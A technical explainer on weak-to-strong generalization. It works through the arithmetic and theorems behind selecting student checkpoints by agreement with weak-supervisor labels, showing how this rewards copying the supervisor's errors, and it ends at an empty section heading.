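# Choosing models by agreement with held-out weak labels, and the bias toward imitating the supervisor

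## What does it mean to choose a model by its agreement with a weak supervisor?

Model selection means picking one trained model from several candidates. Developers usually score each candidate on examples that were held out of training and whose correct answers they know. Sometimes nobody has the correct answers, and the only labels come from a weak supervisor that makes mistakes. The supervisor may be a smaller model, a person without the needed expertise, or a set of hand-written rules. A developer can still train a stronger model on these labels and rank the candidates by how often each one gives the supervisor's answer on held-out examples. The flaw in this score, called held-out agreement, is that a candidate loses credit whenever it is right and the supervisor is wrong.

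The problem matters in AI safety because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a million lines of very complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge. The team, at OpenAI, studied an analogous case in which a small language model stood in for the human and a large one for the more capable model. Most later experiments follow their design.

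### An example, and the terms

Suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages into complaints and everything else. It has a small model that sorts 80% of messages correctly but takes sarcasm literally, so it fails to label "Thank you so much for my third broken kettle" as a complaint. This small model is the weak supervisor, and each of its answers, right or wrong, is a weak label. The true label reflects what the customer meant. The shop trains a large language model, the student, on the weak labels. The shop hopes that the student can already recognize sarcasm from its earlier training on text and only needs the weak labels to learn what the task is.

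To measure how far this hope comes true, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same large model reaches when it trains on true labels. If the student gets 89% of messages right and the ceiling is 95%, the PGR is (89 − 80) / (95 − 80), or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its failure to recognize sarcasm, would have a PGR of zero, as EleutherAI, an open-source research group, points out in its replication. Every term in the formula needs true labels, so researchers can compute the PGR only in experiments where they have those labels and hide them from the student.

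Training produces many possible students. The model changes a little with every batch of examples, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each change or the number of epochs (full passes through the training data), and each combination gives another set of checkpoints. Early stopping means ending a run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, once the score on held-out data stops improving.

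The choice among these candidates can matter a good deal, because a student may improve and then get worse during a single training run. In the reward-modelling experiments of Burns and colleagues, where the student learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person prefers, true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch when the student was much larger than its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with plentiful data, the early-stopped student fits every correctly labelled training item and none of the wrongly labelled ones. A developer would like to find the best stopping point, but without true labels has to look for it indirectly.

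### The procedure

1. Divide the unlabelled examples into a training part and a held-out part. Near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same passage, should stay together on one side.
2. Let the weak supervisor label both parts.
3. Train the student on the training part, and save the candidates: checkpoints from one run, or from several runs with different settings.
4. Have each candidate answer the held-out examples, and score its answers against the supervisor's.
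5. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Experiments need two more sets of data, both with true labels, as EleutherAI's list of its splits shows. EleutherAI trained the supervisor on one and tested the supervisor, student and ceiling on the other. It chose which student to test using the validation set, which had only the weak supervisor's predictions as labels.

Written as a formula, the held-out agreement of a candidate s with supervisor w on n held-out items is

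agreement(s) = (number of items with s(x) = w(x)) / n

and its accuracy is the same fraction with the true label y in place of w(x). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep the corresponding pair of losses apart in their theory. Their student minimises its expected loss against the weak labels, while they count it a success only if its expected loss against the true labels falls below the supervisor's. Steps 4 and 5 estimate the loss of the first kind and leave the second unmeasured.

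### Three ways to score agreement

A weak supervisor usually gives a probability, called a soft label, such as a 0.7 probability that a message is a complaint. Rounding this to "complaint" produces a hardened label. The simplest score is accuracy against hardened labels, the fraction just defined. This score ignores the student's confidence, so a student that gives "complaint" a probability of 0.51 matches the label just as well as one that gives it 0.99.

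Cross-entropy keeps the probabilities. If the supervisor's probability is p and the student's is q, the item costs

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and the developer keeps the candidate with the lowest average cost. For a given p the cost is lowest when q equals p, so the ideal student under this score reproduces the supervisor's doubts along with its answers. With p = 0.7, a student that also says 0.7 pays about 0.61 (in natural logarithms), while a student that says 0.95 pays about 0.93. It pays the extra even if the message is a complaint and its confidence is justified. Cross-entropy can therefore penalise a better-informed student on items where the two give the same answer.

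The remaining common score is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which depends only on how the student ranks the items. It is the chance that the student gives a higher probability to a random held-out item that the supervisor called a complaint than to a random one that it did not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Raising or lowering all the probabilities together doesn't change their order, so a student that is too cautious across the board is not penalized. Its score still drops whenever it ranks a sarcastic complaint that the supervisor missed above a message that the supervisor called a complaint.

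These scores may pick different checkpoints. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares validation criteria in ordinary supervised classification. It treats the choice between a loss such as cross-entropy and a target metric such as accuracy as a choice of model, because the validation score determines which saved checkpoint is kept. Weak labels add a further mismatch, because all three scores use the supervisor's answers as the standard.

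### Who selects this way

Burns and colleagues did so in part of their work. For their 22 language tasks, all turned into yes-or-no questions, they trained for up to two epochs and stopped early on accuracy against weak labels in a held-out validation set. They did the same in their experiments with linear probes, where the large model stays frozen and only a small new classifier on top of it learns: these ran for 200 epochs, with early stopping on agreement. The chess students, by contrast, trained for five epochs and the reward models for one, with no early stopping at all. A comparison between the paper's good results on language tasks and its poor ones on reward modelling is thus also, to some extent, a comparison between two stopping practices. (Its analysis of how often students of different sizes repeat their supervisor's errors describes them as trained without early stopping, too.)

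The team used weak labels to pick the checkpoint, but they checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods, so true labels also influenced the choice of method. To guard against fooling themselves, they held back the largest model and about half of the language tasks.

EleutherAI also chose models by their agreement with weak labels, but used a different score to measure it. It trained Llama 3 8B for three epochs on the predictions of the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, with early stopping based on ROC AUC against a validation set of weak predictions. Both this and the OpenAI work used models that are now several generations old.

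More recent papers often have no such step. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) have the student use its own answer in place of the weak label on questions it probably knows. They trained every model for two epochs with the default settings of OpenAI's published code and the same constants throughout, and they name no stopping criterion. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also used one fixed recipe for all the methods they compared. They ran one or three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the amount of data, or twenty epochs of reinforcement learning for mathematics. A fixed recipe avoids picking the model that best imitates the supervisor at the end of each run, but someone still has to choose the training length, and a length that suits one pair of models may be too long for another.

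These papers also use true labels in less obvious ways. For chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried several ways of sampling moves from each trained model and reported the best accuracy. In their question-answering experiments, they used the training set's true labels to set how many examples each method could keep, though not which ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) filtered out doubtful weak labels at several thresholds, compared the resulting students on the test set's true answers, and reported peak values, including a PGR of 120.50% for a Llama 3 70B student on grade-school mathematics. This is a fair way to show what filtering can achieve, but a developer without true labels could not have known which threshold to use and should expect somewhat lower results.

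The criterion is also used outside AI safety. Zhou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Modalities*, adapt models of satellite images to new sensors for which no labels exist. They choose settings and stopping points by agreement with the original model, multiplied by a score on labelled data, and report that the product follows the true test score. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead avoids selecting by agreement with noisy labels. It separates real short-lived events in telescope images from false detections, using a survey whose "false" class contains some real events. The researchers therefore ignore validation accuracy when they pick a checkpoint and look at how many artificially injected events the model wrongly rejects, because they trust those labels most. Few weak-to-strong problems have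 a class with labels that can be trusted in this way.

### What held-out agreement catches, and what it misses

This criterion is appealing because it only requires running the supervisor on some extra examples, and it works where true labels do not exist.

Agreement with held-out weak labels also reveals two real faults, undertraining and memorisation. An undertrained student that has hardly begun to tell complaints from other messages agrees with the supervisor little more often than chance. As it learns the task, both its agreement and its accuracy rise, because the supervisor is right most of the time. For memorisation, suppose the supervisor mislabelled one message because of an odd typing error. A student that trains long enough can memorise that label, and Yao and colleagues note that too many epochs do make students memorise their supervisor's noise. Memorising one message doesn't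 help the student label new ones, so the held-out score does not rise and may well fall.

Sarcasm is different because the small model misreads it in both the training and held-out messages. Suppose 40 of 1,000 held-out messages are sarcastic complaints, and two checkpoints differ only on those. One labels them praise, and the other correctly labels them complaints. The first agrees with the small model on 40 more messages, so the procedure keeps it. Holding data out protects against patterns that exist only in the training items, but the supervisor's systematic errors also appear in the held-out labels. In ordinary model selection, the held-out labels are true, so a pattern that recurs in them is worth learning.

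Burns and colleagues make the same distinction between memorising items and learning the supervisor's errors. Their reward models lost accuracy within a single epoch, before they saw any training item twice, so repeated exposure to items cannot explain the loss. They add that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. More data usually reduces memorisation, but it makes imitation of the supervisor's errors worse. On the language tasks, early stopping based on weak labels recovered part of what the student had lost by the end of training, but less than early stopping based on true labels would have.

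A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of the model's agreement with the supervisor, but no more information about its accuracy. At 80% agreement, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 0.13 with 100,000.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the developer cannot tell whether the student is better than its supervisor. The example uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The two answers always differ by exactly v, so their mean squared difference is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. If the truth is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. Everything the developer can observe is the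 same in both cases, including the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers. Li and Cai prove that, in at least one of the two cases, any procedure without true labels has at least a one-half chance of misjudging whether the student has improved on the supervisor.

Their theorems cover linear students under squared error and the choice of which supervisors to learn from, so they do not apply directly to checkpoints of a fine-tuned language model. In both cases, though, we don't know whether the student or the supervisor is closer to the truth where they differ. In their setting, a limited number of true labels can provide this information. The number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on the size of the student's representation.

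## How much does the criterion penalise a student for correcting its supervisor?

On a task with two possible answers, we can work out the size of the penalty by counting. A student can disagree with its supervisor's label in two ways. In a correct override, the student corrects a mistake, such as when the supervisor labelled a sarcastic complaint as praise and the student labels it as a complaint. In a harmful override, the student introduces a mistake, such as when it labels a complaint as praise after the supervisor labelled it correctly.

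Write p for the supervisor's accuracy, G for correct overrides as a share of all held-out items, and H for harmful overrides as a share of all held-out items. Every item then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | p − H | H |
| Supervisor wrong | G | 1 − p − G |

The left-hand column holds everything the student gets right, so

accuracy = p + G − H

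The student and supervisor agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer. Adding those two cells gives

agreement = (p − H) + (1 − p − G) = 1 − G − H

Every override lowers agreement with the weak labels by the same amount. This penalty is appropriate for harmful overrides, which also lower accuracy, but it applies equally to correct overrides, which raise accuracy.

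A perfect student corrects all of the supervisor's mistakes and adds none, so G = 1 − p, H = 0, and its agreement with the supervisor is p. A perfect copy of the supervisor scores 1. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the perfect student scores 70%. A student that corrects nothing and gets a further 30% of the items wrong also scores 70%, although its accuracy is 40%.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived the same identity in terms of error rates. Agreement equals 1, minus each classifier's error rate, plus twice the share of items that both get wrong. They wanted to infer the error rates from agreement, which anyone can measure. But two classifiers give one equation with three unknowns, and adding classifiers still leaves too few equations. N classifiers give 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but have 2^N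 − 1 unknown individual and joint error rates. A developer who compares ten checkpoints with one another and with the supervisor is still eleven equations short and needs assumptions, such as that the classifiers err independently.

### Three checkpoints from one run

Suppose the developer holds out 1,000 items and the supervisor labels 700 of them correctly. Three checkpoints from a single training run might look like this (the numbers are invented):

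| Checkpoint | Right labels kept | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 500 | 170 | 200 | 67% | 63% |
| Middle | 650 | 180 | 50 | 83% | 77% |
| Late | 680 | 90 | 20 | 77% | 89% |

At the early checkpoint, the student has not yet learned the task and mislabels 200 examples that the supervisor labelled correctly. By the middle of the run, it mislabels only 50 such examples and still corrects 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes. After that, it learns to predict the supervisor's mistakes, and by the end it corrects only 90.

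Without true labels, the developer sees only the last column. That is enough to reject the early checkpoint, but the late checkpoint scores 12 points higher there than the middle one, even though the middle one is 6 points more accurate. The middle checkpoint loses 3 of those 12 points by getting 30 more examples wrong where the weak label is right, and 9 by correcting 90 more wrong labels. If the same model would reach 90% accuracy after training on true labels, the performance gap recovered is 65% for the middle checkpoint and 35% for the late one, so choosing the late one gives up nearly half of the improvement the middle one offers.

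### When two candidates come out in the right order

Take any two candidates and write ΔG and ΔH for the differences between them, first minus second. Then

difference in accuracy = ΔG − ΔH

difference in agreement = −ΔG − ΔH

Agreement puts the two in the right order when these differences have the same sign, which means that their product is positive. Multiplying out, the product is

(ΔG − ΔH)(−ΔG − ΔH) = (ΔH)² − (ΔG)²

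This is positive exactly when |ΔH| > |ΔG|, so held-out agreement orders two candidates correctly if and only if they differ more in harmful overrides than in correct ones. If the two differences are equal in size, the candidates tie on one of the two scores but not the other.

In the example, the early and middle checkpoints differ by 150 harmful overrides and 10 correct ones, so the criterion ranks them correctly. The middle and late checkpoints differ by 30 harmful overrides and 90 correct ones, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The early and late checkpoints differ by 180 harmful overrides and 80 correct ones, and the late one is better on both scores. A developer who had saved only those two would therefore have chosen the better checkpoint.

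The supervisor's accuracy limits how large ΔG can be, although it does not appear in the rule. A supervisor that is right on 95% of items is wrong on 5%, so two candidates can differ by at most 5 points in correct overrides. If they differ by more than 5 points in harmful overrides, the criterion is sure to rank them correctly. With a supervisor that is right on 70% of items, they must differ by more than 30 points for the same guarantee.

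For squared error, a theorem by Li and Cai separates the part of such a comparison that a developer can observe from the part that needs the truth. Let s and t be two students' predictions and f the true values. The difference between the students' true errors is

average of s² − average of t² − 2 × average of f(s − t)

The first two terms can be computed from the students' predictions alone. The last also depends on the true values, but only through how they align with the difference between the students' predictions. Classification is similar because two students can differ in accuracy only on items they answer differently. Neither expression includes the supervisor's answers.

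### The reward for shared errors

A second way of writing agreement shows what the late checkpoint gains. Let a be the student's accuracy. If the student and supervisor made mistakes independently, both would be right on a share p × a of the items. The covariance of their correctness is the actual share that both get right minus p × a, and it is positive when they tend to fail on the same items.

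The share that both get wrong is 1 − p − a plus the share that both get right. Adding the two shares together,

agreement = 1 − p − a + 2 × (share both get right)

and putting p × a plus the covariance in place of that share gives

agreement = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × a + 2 × covariance

The first two terms are the agreement expected by chance between two classifiers with these accuracies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtract this quantity when they test whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures, because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures even if they work differently. Held-out agreement includes both this quantity and the covariance term.

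The covariance counts double because moving one of the student's errors can change its agreement with the supervisor on two items. Suppose the student stops making one harmful override and one correct override. Its accuracy stays the same, but one of its errors has moved from an item the supervisor gets right to an item the supervisor gets wrong. The student now agrees with the supervisor on both, so its score rises by two items. The rise is the same whether the student learned the supervisor's mistake or made the same error because the item is hard.

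With p = 70%, each point of accuracy adds 0.4 points of agreement, and each point of covariance adds 2. Between the middle and late checkpoints, accuracy falls by 6 points, which lowers agreement by 2.4 points. Covariance rises from 0.069 to 0.141, which raises agreement by 14.4 points. Together these changes give the late checkpoint its 12-point lead in agreement. Accuracy counts for even less when the supervisor is weaker. At p = 55%, each point of accuracy adds only 0.1 points of agreement.

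Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more concrete reading. They imagine a classifier that copies another's response with some fixed probability and otherwise responds independently. If both are equally accurate, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, equals the copying probability. For unequal accuracies they add a correction factor, and their formula then implies that

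covariance = copying probability × p(1 − p)

Applied to the example, this model gives the following figures:

| Checkpoint | Covariance | Copies the supervisor on | Accuracy when not copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.031 | 15% of items | 66% |
| Middle | 0.069 | 33% | 89% |
| Late | 0.141 | 67% | 91% |

On this reading, the late checkpoint judges slightly better than the middle one and does worse only because it copies twice as often. Real students do not copy at random, and a supervisor's sarcasm errors are easier to copy than its typing-error ones, so the percentages describe the counts but shouldn't be taken as a mechanism. Klein and colleagues also prove that kappa is zero whenever exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect. The covariance term is therefore zero for a perfect student, and its score is the chance level, (1 − p) + (2p − 1) = p.

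The same arithmetic settles when agreement can stand in for accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) compares a classifier with a whole collection of others. With a single supervisor, its identity becomes

accuracy − agreement = supervisor's error rate − 2 × (share both get wrong)

Agreement equals accuracy when the student repeats exactly half of the supervisor's mistakes, and overstates it when the student repeats more. The late checkpoint repeats 210 of 300, so agreement overstates its accuracy by 12 points. The middle checkpoint repeats 120, so agreement understates its accuracy by 6 points. When Burns and colleagues added a loss term that encourages confident predictions, a few of their students agreed with the supervisor less often than they were right. On yes-or-no tasks, this is possible only if those students repeated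 fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

### A cap on improvement

Since G + H = 1 − agreement, the formula for accuracy can also take this form:

accuracy = p + (1 − agreement) − 2H

A student can improve on its supervisor only where the two disagree. Since H can't be negative, the student's accuracy is at most p + (1 − agreement). With p = 70%, a student at 89% agreement can't exceed 81%, even if all its overrides are correct. The late checkpoint falls 4 points short of this limit because 2% of the items are harmful overrides, and each one both adds an error and takes the place of a possible correction. With the 90% ceiling, any student at that level of agreement has a PGR of at most 55%.

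Even without knowing p, a developer can tell that a student with 89% agreement is at most 11 points better or worse than its supervisor. Higher agreement narrows this range, so it rules out large gains as well as large losses.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the well-known bound on losses the trivial bound. By the triangle inequality, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. The same inequality gives the cap on gains, because the student's error is at least the supervisor's error minus that rate. Their experiment shows how wide the range between these limits can be. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts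 were equal. The student was a simple classifier trained on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors.

| Reviews that the rule labelled | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with rule | Error range the inequality allows | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 12% | 1% to 23% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 29% | 4% to 62% | 35% |

In both groups, the student disagreed with the rule about as often as the rule was wrong. These disagreements removed most of the errors on negative reviews but slightly increased errors on positive ones. The table gives the worst of five training runs for each student figure, so the figures may not all come from the same run. If they do, the student correctly overrode the rule on about 9.5% of negative reviews and wrongly overrode it on about 2.5%, compared with 13.5% and 15.5% of positive reviews.

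A similar cap holds when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's true loss can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between the two models. They call this a paradox, because training minimises the divergence while a large improvement requires it to be large. Choosing the checkpoint by held-out agreement also favours a small divergence, which adds to the effect of training.

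### More than two possible answers

With several possible answers, the student and supervisor can both be wrong and still disagree. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, for example, a model has to name the best move, and two models can miss it with different moves. If R is the share of items on which the student replaces one wrong answer with another, then

agreement = 1 − G − H − R

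while accuracy is still p + G − H. A perfect student still scores p and a perfect copy still scores 1. The cap remains valid too, but the student falls further below it, because R uses up disagreement without correcting anything.

The ranking rule does change, because the criterion now scores repeating the supervisor's mistake above making a different mistake on the same item. Agreement ranks two candidates correctly when ΔH − ΔG and ΔH + ΔG + ΔR have the same sign, so a difference in R alone can make a correct order wrong or a wrong order correct. Suppose the 1,000 items had many possible answers. The middle checkpoint gives a different wrong answer on 60 of the 120 supervisor mistakes that it fails to correct, and the late one repeats the supervisor's exact answer on all 210 that it fails to correct. Their accuracies are still 83% and 77%, but the middle one's agreement drops from 77% to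 71%, and the late one's lead in agreement grows from 12 points to 18.

Having more than two possible answers gives researchers a way to tell imitation from shared difficulty. Two classifiers that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so their agreement doesn't show why they failed. With twenty options, a student that keeps choosing the same wrong option as the supervisor has probably learned the supervisor's error. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) compares this to two pupils who pick the same wrong options in a test and may share a misunderstanding. Its measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two systems choose the same wrong class on items they both get wrong, corrected for chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it alongside the kappa measure of Geirhos and colleagues, which records only whether each answer is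 right or wrong and so treats all joint errors alike. Both measures need true labels, so they can diagnose imitation in an experiment but can't help a developer who lacks those labels choose a model.

### Cross-entropy and confident corrections

When the score is cross-entropy, the cost of a correction depends on how sure the student is. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7. A student that is 99% sure of the right class pays

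−0.7 log 0.01 − 0.3 log 0.99 ≈ 3.2 nats

(a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms). An undecided student, at 50%, pays 0.69.

| Student's probability for the right class | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (exact copy) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| 0.99 | 3.23 | 1.20 |

The last three students all correct the supervisor, and each would lose one item under hardened labels. Under cross-entropy, the penalty for the most confident of them is more than four times the penalty for the least confident, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

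Cross-entropy does have one advantage over hardened labels, because it also takes the supervisor's doubts into account. If the supervisor gives its own label a probability c and the student gives its chosen answer a probability q, overriding the label costs

(2c − 1) × log(q / (1 − q))

more than agreeing with it at the same confidence. For a student that is 99% sure, this comes to 0.46 nats when c is 0.55 and 4.1 nats when c is 0.95. If the supervisor tends to be unsure where it is wrong, correct overrides will on average cost less than harmful ones, whereas hardened labels charge the same for both. The small model that reads sarcasm literally is a bad case, since it may be very sure that "Thank you so much" is praise.

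Even when the supervisor is well calibrated, cross-entropy can rank an uninformative student above an accurate one. Take items on which the supervisor gives its label a probability of 0.7, and suppose 70% of these labels are right. A student that always gives the true answer 99% has a cross-entropy of 1.39 nats when the supervisor is right and 3.23 when it is wrong, or 1.94 on average. A student that answers 50% to everything scores 0.69, so selection by cross-entropy would keep it. Hardened labels would favour the accurate student, which would agree with 70% of them, against the 50% expected from guessing. The case is extreme, because a student trained on soft labels rarely becomes so confident where its supervisor is unsure, but a training method that rewards confidence moves students in this direction.

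Selecting for low cross-entropy on soft labels works against confident predictions, which may be what a good student needs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the student's true loss that tightens as the student's predictions become more confident, other things being equal. Selecting this way also ties the student's calibration to the supervisor's. A theorem by Yao, Yang and colleagues implies that on a two-class task, if the average KL divergence between supervisor and student is 0.01 nats, their calibration errors differ by at most 10 percentage points.

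Reverse cross-entropy, in the last column of the table, swaps the roles of the student's and supervisor's probabilities. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) argues for the closely related reverse KL divergence as a training loss, because the ordinary version makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including the unreliable parts. In experiments by Xu and colleagues with GPT-2 and early Qwen models, students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained highly accurate even when the researchers pushed the supervisor's probabilities almost to 50%, where ordinary cross-entropy failed. As a selection score, reverse cross-entropy would limit the penalty for a confident correction, here to 1.20 nats. But it would give its lowest, and therefore best, score of 0.36 nats to a student that is completely sure of the supervisor's wrong answer.

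## When does the best match to noisy labels also pick the most accurate model?

Held-out agreement ranked the late checkpoint above the middle one because the student had learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes. A student can't learn to predict mistakes that are random. Suppose the supervisor recognises every complaint but gives the opposite answer with probability e, whatever the message is about.

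### Errors that fall at random

Let a be the student's accuracy. Where the student is right, it matches the weak label unless the supervisor flipped its answer, which leaves a share 1 − e. Where the student is wrong, it matches only if the supervisor did flip, which is a share e. Together,

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e) × a

This is the earlier formula with a covariance of zero. If e is below one half, agreement rises linearly with accuracy, so ranking candidates by agreement also ranks them by accuracy. With e = 0.3, students as accurate as the early, middle and late checkpoints (67%, 83% and 77%) would agree with the supervisor on 56.8%, 63.2% and 60.8% of items, and the developer would keep the middle one.

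The rule about overrides gives the same result. When a student learns to answer 100 more items correctly, it makes about 30 more correct overrides and about 70 fewer harmful ones.

For tasks with c possible answers, Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the corresponding line, assuming that all wrong labels are equally likely:

agreement = (1 − e) − (1 − a) × (1 − ce / (c − 1))

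With ten classes and e = 0.3, a point of accuracy adds 0.67 points of agreement, compared with 0.4 on a yes-or-no task, because a wrong answer and a wrong label rarely match. Agreement ranks models in the same order as accuracy until e reaches (c − 1)/c, or 90% for ten classes, where the labels contain no information. Toner and Storkey checked the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after giving 36% of the items wrong labels. They measured a network's accuracy against both the noisy and the true labels after each epoch, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

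### The price in held-out items

Random errors preserve the order of the candidates but shrink the gaps between them. At an error rate of e = 0.3, a 2-point difference in accuracy becomes a 0.8-point difference in agreement. The random variation in the comparison stays about the same because it comes from the items on which the two candidates disagree. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them matches the label on each of those items, whether or not the label is correct.

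Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, bound the chance that n held-out items put two classifiers in the wrong order. If the labels err independently of the classifiers, the chance is at most

exp(−n × (1 − 2e)² × gap² / 2)

where the gap is the difference in true accuracy. To keep this bound at the same level, n must grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Supervisor's error rate | Agreement gained per point of accuracy | Held-out items needed, relative to true labels |
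|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The actual numbers are smaller than the bound, but their ratio is nearly the same. If two candidates answer 10% of items differently and are 2 points apart in accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% chance of ranking them correctly with about 670 items that have true labels. With labels from a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time, it takes about 4,200.

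If the supervisors are people, a developer could instead ask several of them about each item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget of labels, this is a worse way to compare two classifiers than collecting one label each for more items. At e = 0.3, taking the majority of three votes lowers the error rate to 21.6%, which makes each item about twice as informative but three times as expensive. Their result assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing and that repeated labels err independently. The second assumption fails for a model that gives the same answer every time.

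### A theorem about the top of the ranking

Few supervisors make mistakes equally often on every class. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a result that allows for unequal error rates. It has three assumptions:

- The noise is class-conditional. Once we know an item's true class, nothing else about the item helps to predict its weak label.
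- The noise is diagonally dominant. For every true class, the supervisor gives the right label more often than any particular wrong one.
- A perfect classifier is among those the developer could choose.

Under these assumptions, the perfect classifier has the highest agreement with the weak labels, and that agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy. The proof goes class by class. On pictures of cats, a candidate that always answers "cat" matches the weak label whenever the supervisor is right. Any other answer matches less often, by the second assumption. The first assumption rules out a candidate that can tell which cats the supervisor will call dogs.

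Chen and colleagues also bound the true error of a candidate that comes close to this maximum:

1 − accuracy ≤ (supervisor's accuracy − agreement) / d

Here d is the smallest margin, over all classes, by which the right label is more likely than any wrong one. If the supervisor labels both classes of a yes-or-no task correctly 70% of the time, d is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A candidate with 68% agreement then has an error rate of at most (70% − 68%) / 0.4 = 5%. At 60% agreement, the limit is 25%.

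Their last result concerns the size of the held-out set. With probability at least 1 − δ, agreement measured on n items exceeds the candidate's long-run agreement by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.048. Chen and colleagues call it very tight and conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable enough for model selection. That seems too optimistic, because the 4.8 points measure agreement with the noisy labels. Dividing by d = 0.4 converts them to 12 points of accuracy, which is more than the difference between most checkpoints a developer would find hard to choose between. The bound also applies only to a single candidate fixed in advance. Covering the best of 20 candidates at the same confidence raises it to 0.062.

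Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, restate the theorem with a two-sided version of the sample bound and use it to justify replacing true labels with noisy ones in a method for correcting training labels. The method reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 80% symmetric noise applied to the labels.

Chen and colleagues tested model selection on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They corrupted the labels of the 50,000 training images, held out 5,000 of these images, and kept the model from the epoch that agreed best with the corrupted held-out labels. In the table, "uniform" noise spreads errors over all the other classes. The other noise types change each affected label to one particular wrong class, such as a similar one on CIFAR-10 (deer becomes horse) or the next one in the list on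 CIFAR-100.

| Data and noise | True accuracy, last epoch | True accuracy, selected epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar class | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 38.3% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% next class | 51.1% | 54.5% |

These results are for ordinary cross-entropy training, which memorises many wrong labels by the last epoch. With co-teaching, a method designed to resist noise, selection raised accuracy only from 92.2% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. All of these comparisons use no selection as the baseline, so they don't show how much a developer loses by selecting with noisy labels instead of true ones.

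Chen and colleagues compared selection on noisy and true labels using Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures whose labels come from the text around them. Selecting on 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.12% accuracy, and selecting on 14,000 true labels gave 68.99%. This is encouraging because the label errors are real and need not depend on the class alone. But the choice of epoch made little difference in either run, since the last epochs scored 68.05% and 67.91%, about one point lower.

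### The order below the top

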